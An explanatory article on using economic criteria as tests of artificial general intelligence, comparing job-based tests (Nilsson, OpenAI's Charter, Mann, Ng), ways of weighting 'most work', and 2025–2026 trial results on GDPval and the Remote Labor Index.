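# Economic tests of artificial general intelligence: jobs, company values and growth as criteria

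## What it means to test intelligence by its economic effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. People dispute the exact definition, and economic tests are one way to try to settle the dispute or avoid it. Under an economic test, AGI counts as present once a stated economic condition is met, such as machines being able to do most paid jobs, an AI company earning a certain profit, or a country's output growing several times faster than usual.

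In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would be before an AI could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI." Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that few AI researchers accept that definition. Most prefer one based on a wide range of human cognitive skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, uses a scale on which 100% means AGI. The best model the team tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 57%. Huang and the researchers could have agreed on everything the software did and still disagreed about whether it was AGI, because they defined AGI differently.

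The dispute resumed in September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all."

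### Why AGI has no agreed test

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. He meant systems that rival the human brain and that people could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need a human intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same name a few years afterwards for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. Goertzel and Legg wanted to distinguish their ambition from the "narrow" AI of the time, programs that each did one task.

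The term began as a claim about breadth and has since also become a claim about level of performance. A system can have one without the other. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about breadth, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does, can hold that AGI arrived years ago. Anyone who also requires human-level performance has to specify whether that means the level of the median adult, a well-educated one, or the best expert in each field.

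The many proposed tests for AGI include making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, passing batteries of psychological tests, and holding down a job. The AGI Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argues that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test.

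### From imitation and exams to paying customers

The oldest proposal is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing set out in 1950. A human interrogator holds text conversations with two hidden players, a person and a computer, and has to identify the computer. Turing proposed that a computer can think if it misleads interrogators often enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that he left much open, including how long the game lasts and how many rounds to play. Many later versions take their pass mark from a prediction he made in passing, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes.

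The trouble is that the winning skill is passing for a person. ELIZA, a chatbot from the mid-1960s, played a psychotherapist and covered its weak grasp of language with replies such as "Tell me more". It fooled some of its users anyway. Modern language models do far better. In experiments that Cameron Jones ran as a doctoral student, interrogators took the models for human as often as they took actual humans for human, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Jones said that with the right prompts the models could match people in tone, directness, humour and fallibility. Fallibility is an odd thing to find on that list. A machine can gain marks in the imitation game by making human mistakes, and no employer would pay extra for those. (Whether any machine has really passed is itself open to argument. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, no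 reported pass up to the time of its entry had kept to Turing's own conditions.)

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, avoid the problem of imitation but have two others, saturation and contamination. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. Across 60 widely used text benchmarks, age and scale strongly predicted saturation, and keeping the test questions private made little difference. Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, so the model may have been trained on the answers. As a result, reported scores overstate real ability, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026).

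AI systems can now saturate a benchmark within months. In March 2026 the researcher François Chollet and his collaborators launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an AI has to work out the goal for itself. Kahn described the abilities it required as still at the frontier of research. On 3 September Brockman declared the benchmark saturated, after Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The foundation that runs the benchmark considered this meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI.

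Against that background, paid work looks like an attractive test. Customers choose tasks for their own reasons, lose money if the results are wrong, and can stop paying. Developers also can't train a model on the invoices a firm will receive next month. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" based on the jobs people do. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses his proposal approvingly. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, finds that definitions have shifted over the decades towards measurable, practical criteria, particularly performance on human jobs.

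Customers are harder to fool than a judge in a Turing test, but people sometimes buy products that don't work, and companies sometimes buy software because their competitors have. Burnell and colleagues want to use both approaches, with tests of cognitive ability to explain why a model fails and evaluations of whole workflows to guide deployment and predict economic impact.

### Ability, trial, use and effect

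People say "AI can do bookkeeping" to make at least four different claims. A small firm's bookkeeper records invoices, matches the bank statement against the ledger, chases missing receipts and closes the accounts each month. The claims about this job range from weaker to stronger, and each needs its own evidence.

The lowest level is *ability*, which means that some AI system could do the job if a firm gave it the files, software access and instructions, even if nobody has tried this.

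*Trial* comes next. For example, an accountant gives the system three months of a real firm's records, checks the finished accounts, and finds them acceptable. This is evidence of ability, but its strength depends on whose records they were, whether someone tidied them beforehand, and how many errors the accountant would tolerate.

The level above that is *use*, where employers rely on the system for their ordinary bookkeeping, outside any experiment and with their own money at stake. Economists call the spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use its diffusion. Price, law, insurance, old software and habit all affect its speed.

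*Effect*, at the top, means that the economy has changed as a result. Firms might employ fewer bookkeepers or pay them less, accounts might become cheaper, or former bookkeepers might produce something else. A fall in bookkeepers' pay is not enough to show an effect, since pay can fall for many reasons.

A claim can hold at one level and fail at the next. The system might do well in its trial but find no users because the law requires a human signature on the accounts. Or it might be used everywhere while the number of bookkeepers stays the same or even rises. Huang told Fridman that computer vision became superhuman at reading scans around 2020 and went into every radiology platform, and that the number of radiologists grew because faster reading let hospitals treat more patients. The number of bookkeepers could also grow if cheap bookkeeping led many more small firms to keep proper accounts.

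It is also unsafe to infer a lower rung of the ladder from a higher one. A firm may adopt a poor system because it costs almost nothing, so use does not guarantee that the work would satisfy an accountant. Success in one job is also little evidence of generality, since an ordinary accounting package could reach the top rung without being able to write a letter. Economic tests therefore require breadth, such as most jobs or the output of a whole country.

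The main families of tests stand on different rungs:

| Family | Typical condition | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI could do most paid work, has done it acceptably, or has replaced the workers | Ability, trial, or use and effect, depending on the wording |
| Profits | An AI company earns a set sum | Use, as far as customers' payments reveal it |
| Valuations | An AI builds a company worth a set sum, or firms outside AI lose their value | Mostly expected use and expected effect |
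| Interest rates | Rates rise sharply after subtracting inflation | Expected effect |
| Growth | National output grows far above its usual rate | Effect |

The exact wording matters in the first row. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which a system could do before any employer used it. A test that requires workers to have been replaced is much harder to pass, though the two may sound much the same in a headline.

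Valuations and interest rates reflect the expected economic effects of AGI, because financial prices depend on what investors think will happen. They can move before anyone has used AGI, or in anticipation of an AGI that never arrives.

These tests often refer to gross domestic product (GDP) and growth. GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, usually a year. Growth normally means the yearly rise in GDP after subtracting inflation.

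The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. If firms replaced their bookkeepers with a program and kept the savings as profit, the labour share would fall, other things being equal.

Discounting converts a future sum into its value today. At a yearly rate r, a payment of X due in t years is worth X / (1 + r)^t now, so $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 at 5%. Investors value a company by discounting the profits they expect from it, so their beliefs about AI in the 2030s can change its share price today.

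### Definitions, indicators and two ways of being wrong

Any of these conditions can serve as a definition of AGI or as an indicator of it. A definition fixes what the term means, while an indicator is only evidence that AGI exists, as a fever is evidence of an infection. An indicator can produce a false positive, as when heatstroke causes a fever without an infection, or a false negative, as when someone with an infection has a normal temperature.

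"I don't want to give a definition of thinking," Turing said in 1952. He thought that doing well in his game was enough to show that a machine thinks, but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly. His test therefore openly allows false negatives. His critics and defenders disagree about whether it also allows false positives. Some philosophers read a pass as logically sufficient for intelligence, which would rule false positives out. Others read it as ordinary, fallible evidence.

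There have been false positives in AI before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." They cautioned that there might be some trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. Machines later beat the best human players but could do little else. MIRI gives self-driving cars as a similar example. An AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken them for a sign of AGI, but Google got its early cars to work partly by mapping almost every road in detail beforehand.

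Economic indicators can give both false positives and false negatives. A steep fall in the number of employed bookkeepers, for example, would be a false positive if conventional software or a recession caused it. An AI with the full range of human abilities might also exist without causing such a fall, a false negative, because it costs more to run than a bookkeeper's salary or because its developer has not released it.

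An economic condition used as a definition cannot be wrong in this way, because meeting the condition is then what "AGI" means. People can still object that the definition is a bad one because it applies the word to something they don't care about. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised this objection to OpenAI's charter when she asked Information Age why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. Someone who treats paid work purely as an indicator of AGI needs to know how often the indicator is wrong.

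But counting those errors requires a definition of AGI that is separate from the test, and Huang and the researchers disagree about that definition. If an AI built a billion-dollar company, anyone who had adopted Fridman's condition as a definition would have to call it AGI. A researcher who requires the full range of human cognitive skills could count the same AI as a false positive.

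## Ability to do the jobs people are paid for

Most job-based tests of AGI concern ability or trial, the two lowest rungs of the ladder. The four most discussed versions are Nils Nilsson's employment test of 2005, the definition in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the "economic Turing test" that Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann described in 2025, and the Turing-AGI Test that the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed in January 2026. One system could pass some of these tests and fail others, although people often treat them as interchangeable.

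### Nilsson's list and OpenAI's sentence

Nilsson set out his test in the *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" In the long extract that the Foresight Institute reproduces, he required AI programs to "be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He proposed to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform "acceptably" and did not set a pass mark, so a score of 30% would be informative even if machines never reached 100%.

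Nilsson showed which jobs he meant by printing a sample of 22 from a list called America's Job Bank. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes financial examiner, computer programmer and paralegal, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. Physical work was therefore part of the test from the start, and his *The Future of Work* still described the goal as automating every human task, "cognitive as well as physical". He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things.

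Nilsson then softened his wording from machines performing jobs to machines being able to automate them, whether or not any employer had done so. MIRI quotes part of his reason, which was that many of today's jobs will probably vanish, as buggy-whip making did. Cars put the whip makers out of work without any machine learning their trade, so counting vanished jobs would overstate what machines can do. The change also meant that the test measured ability rather than use, so a competent AI bookkeeper would not fail just because the law required a human to sign the accounts.

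Someone still has to establish the ability. MIRI suggests drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Exams are cheap and anyone can repeat them. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that human tests can give misleading results for AI, because their designers built them to tell human beings apart or to judge whether a human is fit for something. A bookkeeping exam contains no question on whether the candidate will remember on Thursday what the client said on Monday, since nearly every human candidate would. Realistic tasks may not close the gap either: GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's job-task benchmark GDPval while AI's economic effects stayed muted, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*

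OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably". A program that kept books as well as a competent bookkeeper, but no better, would meet Nilsson's standard but not the Charter's. "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person at the controls, such as a tractor with a driver.

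The rest of the sentence is vague. OpenAI gave no list of jobs and no date for such a list, and it did not say who would judge, which humans the systems have to beat, or whether lifting a patient out of bed counts as much as writing a contract. This vagueness began to matter once AGI became a term in the company's contracts. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's aims and kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

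### Hiring decisions and secret assignments

In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 podcast interview, Mann describes a test that the employer judges. A firm contracts an agent to do a particular job for one month or three. If the firm then decides to hire the agent, and the agent turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. To extend the test to the whole economy, Mann would assemble a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation, and see whether the AI could pass for about half of the basket, weighted by pay.

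Mann said that the idea was not his and that the exact thresholds don't matter much. He also said that passing would show "transformative AI", AI defined by the size of its effect on society, and that he tends not to use the term AGI any more. Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, the page for the episode, nevertheless describes the test as a way of "knowing when we've achieved AGI". Neither label quite fits the test, which measures whether employers would want the AI after a trial. Mann predicted that large changes in output and employment would follow, but slowly, because institutions are slow to change. Since he defines transformative AI by its effect on society, a pass could only be an indicator of it.

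A three-month trial shows an employer much that an exam misses, such as whether a bookkeeper notices a strange invoice, admits a mistake, and still knows in March what a client asked for in January. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) contrasts Nilsson with Turing: Nilsson cared whether a machine could do useful work, not whether it could fool anyone into thinking it was human. Mann's version brings back the deception, because the employer isn't supposed to know the worker is a machine. A colleague might guess the truth from the speed of the replies, which has nothing to do with the quality of the work, and anyone would see at once that a roofer was a robot. So although Mann did not exclude physical jobs, his procedure suits only work that people can do out of sight.

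He also did not specify a wage. An AI that charges a tenth of a bookkeeper's salary could get the job with work that no employer would accept at full salary. A careful version of the test would set the AI's pay at the going rate.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes testing whether an AI can do a job, without requiring it to pass as human. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The test excludes physical jobs because the subject works under the same conditions as a remote worker without a webcam.

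Ng wanted the test to be hard. He thinks the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work, while companies that say AGI is near usually mean something much easier. He thinks this gap misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. He would be glad to see every AI fail the test, since that might partly deflate a bubble.

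The judge keeps the assignment secret until the test begins, so developers cannot tune a model to it as they can to a published benchmark. The number of assignments an AI must pass also matters. If an AI can do a fraction p of all remote jobs and judges draw jobs at random, it will pass n assignments in a row with probability p^n. An AI that can do only half the jobs will pass a single assignment half the time, and its maker could then truthfully announce that it passed. Five straight passes would be fairly good evidence that an AI can do more than half the jobs, because one that can do exactly half would manage that only about 3% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that it can do more than nine jobs in ten takes about 29 straight passes (0.9^29 is just under 5%), or nearly three months of testing at three days each.

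Judges might not choose tasks at random, since Ng lets them design any experience they like. A determined judge would look for the work that the AI does worst. Passing would then be evidence that the AI can do something closer to all remote work than most of it.

| | Employment test | OpenAI's Charter | Economic Turing test | Turing-AGI Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Not named | Not named | An employer who doesn't know the worker is a machine | A judge who designs the assignment |
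| Length | Not stated | Not stated | One or three months per job | Several days |
| Jobs | Those people ordinarily do, with a long list as a guide | "Most economically valuable work", no list | A basket, with a pass at about half of its pay | Any remote work the judge chooses |
| Standard | Acceptable | Better than humans | Good enough to hire | As good as a skilled human |
| Physical work | Included | Not stated | Not stated, but hard to fit in | Excluded |

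The bottom row matters because at least eight of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs require physical work on site, including dishwashing, farm work and repairing small engines. An AI with no body could therefore do at most 14 of the 22, or 64%, however capable it was, but it could still pass Ng's test. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills because its subject is the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that neither including nor excluding physical work is neutral, because either choice builds in a view of which tasks are valuable. That seems right, especially for a test about pay, since people do pay cleaners and care workers.

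### What "most work" counts

Even when people agree on which jobs to count, whether an AI can do "most" of them depends on the unit used, such as workers or pay. Suppose a small town's only workers are six care workers who earn $30,000 a year each and four programmers who earn $150,000 each. An AI that can do the programming but none of the care work can do the jobs of 40% of the workers, but those jobs account for 77% of total pay ($600,000 of $780,000).

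| What the AI can do | Share of job titles | Share of workers | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming only | 50% | 40% | 77% |
| Care work only | 50% | 60% | 23% |

An AI that did only the care work would do "most work" measured by headcount, but less than a quarter of it measured by pay. If the test excludes physical jobs, the care work no longer counts, and the programming AI does all of the remaining work.

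Mann specified weighting jobs by pay. OpenAI did not specify a weighting, though "economically valuable" suggests pay more than number of workers. Nilsson's "fraction of these jobs" most naturally means a count of job titles, in which case geographer counts as much as retail salesperson, although there are far more salespeople. His score would also depend on how finely the list divides jobs. If it split programmers into three specialities and left care work as one title, the programming AI's score would rise from one title in two to three in four, although its abilities had not changed.

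Weighting jobs by pay makes sense for estimating how much of a country's wage bill AI could compete for, where a headcount would be misleading. A headcount is more useful to a government worried about how many people might need new work. It is harder to see why either figure should measure intelligence. Suppose care workers became so scarce that their pay rose to $100,000. The programming AI's share of pay would fall from 77% to exactly 50%, and it would no longer be able to do "most" of the town's work, although the software had not changed. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, counts for nothing under any of these weightings.

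*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) remarks that Nilsson's percentage sidesteps the issue of what general intelligence is. Avoiding that issue is part of the measure's appeal, but whoever picks the weights still has to address it by deciding how much each ability counts.

An AI can do most of the tasks in a job without being able to do the whole job. In the interview recorded in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann said that an AI customer-service product resolved 82% of queries with no human involved, and that the AI model Claude wrote about 95% of the code at Anthropic. These figures measure the share of work done within a job, not the share of jobs an AI could hold. The human agents moved on to harder queries, and the programmers, by his estimate, produced ten or twenty times more code. An AI might handle four-fifths of the tasks in every job and still fail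 Mann's test for all of them, if no employer would hire a worker who left the last fifth undone.

### The date on the job list

*Why Are there Still So Many Jobs?* reports that agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and attributes most of the fall to technology, including automated machinery. Machines can thus do a very large part of the work that people did in 1900, but tractors and combine harvesters don't do a large part of the work that is valuable today. When machines take over a kind of work, it becomes cheap, and the people who used to do it find other paid work.

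A hypothetical village shows how much the answers can differ. It has 100 workers, 60 of them farmers, and each earns $20,000 a year. Machines then take over all the farming for $60,000 a year, compared with the $1.2 million the farmers cost. The 60 farmers become nurses, mechanics and musicians at their old pay.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the old jobs that the machines can do | 60% |
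| Share of the jobs people now hold that the machines can do | 0% |
| Machines' share of what the village now spends on work | 2.9% |

The same machines comfortably pass a test of "most work" if the list of jobs was fixed before they arrived, but score zero if the list is updated.

The work done under a job title can change, so a fixed list of titles does not keep the jobs themselves fixed. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, nineteenth-century power looms automated an estimated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but demand for cloth grew so much that the number of weaving jobs rose. A list made before the looms would still include "weaver", and people still held that job, but they now spent the day on the part of the work that the loom could not do.

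*ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, used the farming example to criticize OpenAI's wording. ParrotRobot wrote that more than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, but that it would make no sense to say farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot proposed updating the list of work, so that AGI would mean AI that could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted to it. Workers would then receive much less than half of national income, and AI more than half.

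Another user, robo, disagreed and argued for measuring value as it stands today. In robo's example, someone in 1800 telephones 2025 to find out how much mechanised farm equipment will matter to humanity. The caller asks what share of the modern economy is spent on it and hears a tiny number. The share for top hats is also tiny, so the caller concludes that neither will be important. This is a mistake because spending on farm machinery is low partly as a result of its success.

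ParrotRobot answered that the frozen list has its own problem, because ordinary software improving over fifty years could qualify as AGI without anyone ever feeling that AGI had arrived. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining jobs on the old list each year, and displaced workers always find new work. After 35 years the machines can do 1 − 0.98^35 of the original list, or just over half, though they never took over more than 2% of it in a single year. That may be a fair description of economic growth, but hardly anyone uses "AGI" to mean growth.

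ParrotRobot's own definition has a weak spot in its second half, the part about income. It treats doing most of the work and earning most of the income as the same thing, and they can separate. Suppose production needs many equally important tasks, AI does a share a of them at price p, and people do the rest at price 1. Economists describe how readily buyers switch towards whatever is cheaper by a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. AI's share of all spending on tasks is then

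a·p^(1−σ) / (a·p^(1−σ) + 1 − a).

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, an AI that does 90% of the tasks gets 90% of the spending, whatever its price. If σ is 0.5, buyers can't easily replace expensive tasks with more of the cheap ones. An AI that does 90% of the tasks at a hundredth of the human price then gets 47% of the spending. At a ten-thousandth of the human price it gets 8%, and its low price would make it fail a test based on income.

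A higher threshold does not help. Some definitions require AI to match or exceed people at 95% of economically valuable work instead of "most". If the work is defined by the jobs of two hundred years ago, when most people farmed, machines may already have met that standard. If 95% means the share of spending, the world would have to pay $19 for AI for every $1 of wages, and a vastly superhuman AI might never reach that share if computing were plentiful. If 95% means the share of people out of work, the test no longer measures ability.

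The updated list looks like the better choice for recognising AGI, as opposed to judging how important a technology has been. When the village's sixty farmers moved into nursing and music, tractors could not do their new jobs. An AI with the breadth of human ability could, and it would keep scoring highly however often the farmers changed jobs. Scoring well on an updated list requires an ability to pick up new work, which a frozen list can't test.

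The updated list produces false negatives. A shopkeeper who would once have paid a freelancer to write a product description may now try a chatbot first, and advertise the job only if the chatbot fails. Job advertisements then consist increasingly of work that chatbots can't do, and an AI tested on current advertisements could improve for years without its score changing. robo raised a starker case, in which an AI can do any remote job at almost no cost and only manual work keeps its value. Nearly everyone would then do manual work, and the AI could do hardly any of their jobs. ParrotRobot accepted the implication that people in that world would not say they had AGI. But anyone who leaves physical skills out of AGI, as *A Definition of AGI* does, would say they had it. The disagreement here is about whether physical work belongs on the list, and no longer about the list's date.

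### A thousand narrow programs

Nilsson used the plurals "AI programs" and "machines", and OpenAI used "systems". Read literally, either test would let a developer pass with a thousand separate programs, each able to do only one job. The bookkeeping program, for example, might be unable to do a receptionist's work. This raises the question of whether such a collection would be AGI.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the summary of Nilsson's 2005 article, in which he rejects building special-purpose systems. He calls instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that humans do, starting from a minimal, though extensive, set of built-in abilities. But he proposed this as a way to do the research, not as a condition of passing the test. In his lecture slides, he lists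 achievements in game playing, speech recognition and expert judgement, and asks whether some combination of such skills would add up to human-level AI, but doesn't answer the question.

Requiring a single machine would not be enough, because anyone can load a thousand programs onto one computer, add a menu, and call the result one system. The same slides quote Turing's observation that one universal machine, suitably programmed, can do the work of all the others.

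MIRI answers that generality includes applying what one has learned in one field to another. It imagines a "Kludge AI" that researchers assemble from the best narrow programs of the day, and says this system would lack general intelligence because it might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem in an unfamiliar setting. The thousand programs are harder to dismiss than the Kludge AI, which is terrible at most tasks, because they do the jobs. An employer who needs a bookkeeper has no reason to care whether the program could also answer the telephone.

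A collection of specialised systems that can do 1,000 jobs differs from a general system in how much work it takes to add another. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* To adapt Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score relevant data by hand. They compare this to performing brain surgery on someone every time that person faces a new sort of task. The first requirement in their list for a general system, which they adapted from other researchers, is that new tasks should not require reprogramming.

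A tester could check for this directly. The developer would prepare the system on 1,000 jobs from the list, and the tester would then test it on some of the others with only the help a new employee gets: a few weeks of training, the manuals, and a supervisor who answers questions. The thousand programs would fail immediately. Ng's test already works roughly this way, because the AI receives its assignment when its training period begins. Mann's test doesn't appear to, since he did not rule out a developer spending a year preparing a separate agent for each role.

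The collection's lack of generality would also show over time, provided the list of jobs is updated as the economy changes. Suppose the thousand programs cover every job, and each year new kinds of work replace 2% of the jobs on the list. If nobody adds to the collection, it covers 82% of jobs after ten years and less than half after 35. Its makers can keep adding programs, but then much of the generality belongs to them.

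Large language models have made a thousand separate programs, each doing one job, less likely than they were when Nilsson wrote. Mann mentioned that Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to mark up documents, its finance team used it to analyse revenue, and its engineers used it to write software. One model was therefore used in three lines of work, but it has not yet passed the test in any of them, because it was helping human employees who held the jobs.

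### Jobs that no one person could do

To pass the employment test, a machine would also have to do more than anyone expects of a human being. MIRI doubts that any single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, and calls the test a bit "unfair" for that reason. Nilsson's reply to his colleagues, that humans do all of those things, is true only of humans collectively, since no one person can do every job on the list. A machine that could do all 1,500 would match the whole workforce and far exceed any one worker.

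*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) illustrates this with a comic story in which a company announces that it has built AI and invites the reader to try it. The AI fails both tasks the reader sets. Its makers explain that it is human-level, and that most people can't perform those tasks either. The paper concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different, because humans are not general intelligences. *A Definition of AGI* instead keeps the term AGI and sets the standard at the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, explicitly not at their combined knowledge and abilities. It calls this human-level AI, as opposed to economy-level AI, and says that it does not directly predict automation.

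An AI could have the full mental range of one well-educated person and still score very badly on Nilsson's list. It might keep books competently and, with some practice, work as a receptionist or proofreader, but have no idea how to do a paralegal's job. The employment test would then give a false negative for human-level AI. Under the Charter, the result depends on how one reads "humans". If the systems have to beat the people who do each job for a living, an AI equal to one educated adult isn't close to meeting the definition.

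Defenders of the test usually say it should measure what a machine can learn, not what it already knows. MIRI thinks that many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thought and no need for sleep would presumably finish the training much sooner. This defence works if the standard is a talented learner, but not quite if it is the average person, who could probably learn to pack boxes or staff a reception desk but might never become a competent geographer.

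Software also has an advantage over human workers in that its owner can copy it. If one AI can learn any single job in about the time a person takes, its owner can make 1,500 copies and train each for a different occupation. Together, the copies would pass Nilsson's test in full within a few years. Unlike the thousand narrow programs, they could also retrain when the jobs changed.

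## What trials of AI on paid work have found

In October 2025, two papers reported results for AI systems on paid work that seemed to contradict each other. On GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, professionals rated the best model's work as good as or better than an expert's in nearly half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents, which are systems that use software and carry out many steps by themselves. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a standard that a client would accept. Both are trials, the second rung of the ladder, because someone gave an AI work to do and checked the results.

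### GDPval and the office professional

To choose tasks for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer, meaning that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

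Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the human versions. The average task takes an expert seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), describes one in which an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a prospective client, using an Excel price list and looking up the relevant health standards online.

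Other experts in the same occupation judged the work on 220 of the tasks. They ranked unlabelled pieces of work against each other, spending more than an hour on the average comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the human's work in 47.6% of cases. When the experts preferred the human's work, it was usually because the model had not fully followed the instructions. Some losses were due to the work's appearance, and a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts raised its win rate by five percentage points. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

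A model as good as the experts would win as often as it lost. Because the score counts both wins and ties, that model would score (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of comparisons that end in ties. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14% by February 2026, so it beat the human more than twice as often as it lost. Its score was 74%, compared with the 57% expected of a model equal to the experts at that rate of ties.

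In September 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the likely onset of AGI in its Charter's sense of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Yet it gave no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, cites other tests, including a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI may have left out GDPval because the test was already close to saturation in February. Still, GDPval is the company's own measure of economically valuable work, and a result would make its claim about Astra easier to assess.

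### The Remote Labor Index and the paying client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly used projects that clients had already paid for. They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average. After checking and cleaning these samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

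Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails.

The rate jumped in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some early accounts, including Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The 16.1% figure is consistent with 35 successes in 218 projects, and the 15.8% figure with 38 in all 240. The July scores predate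 the release of Astra.

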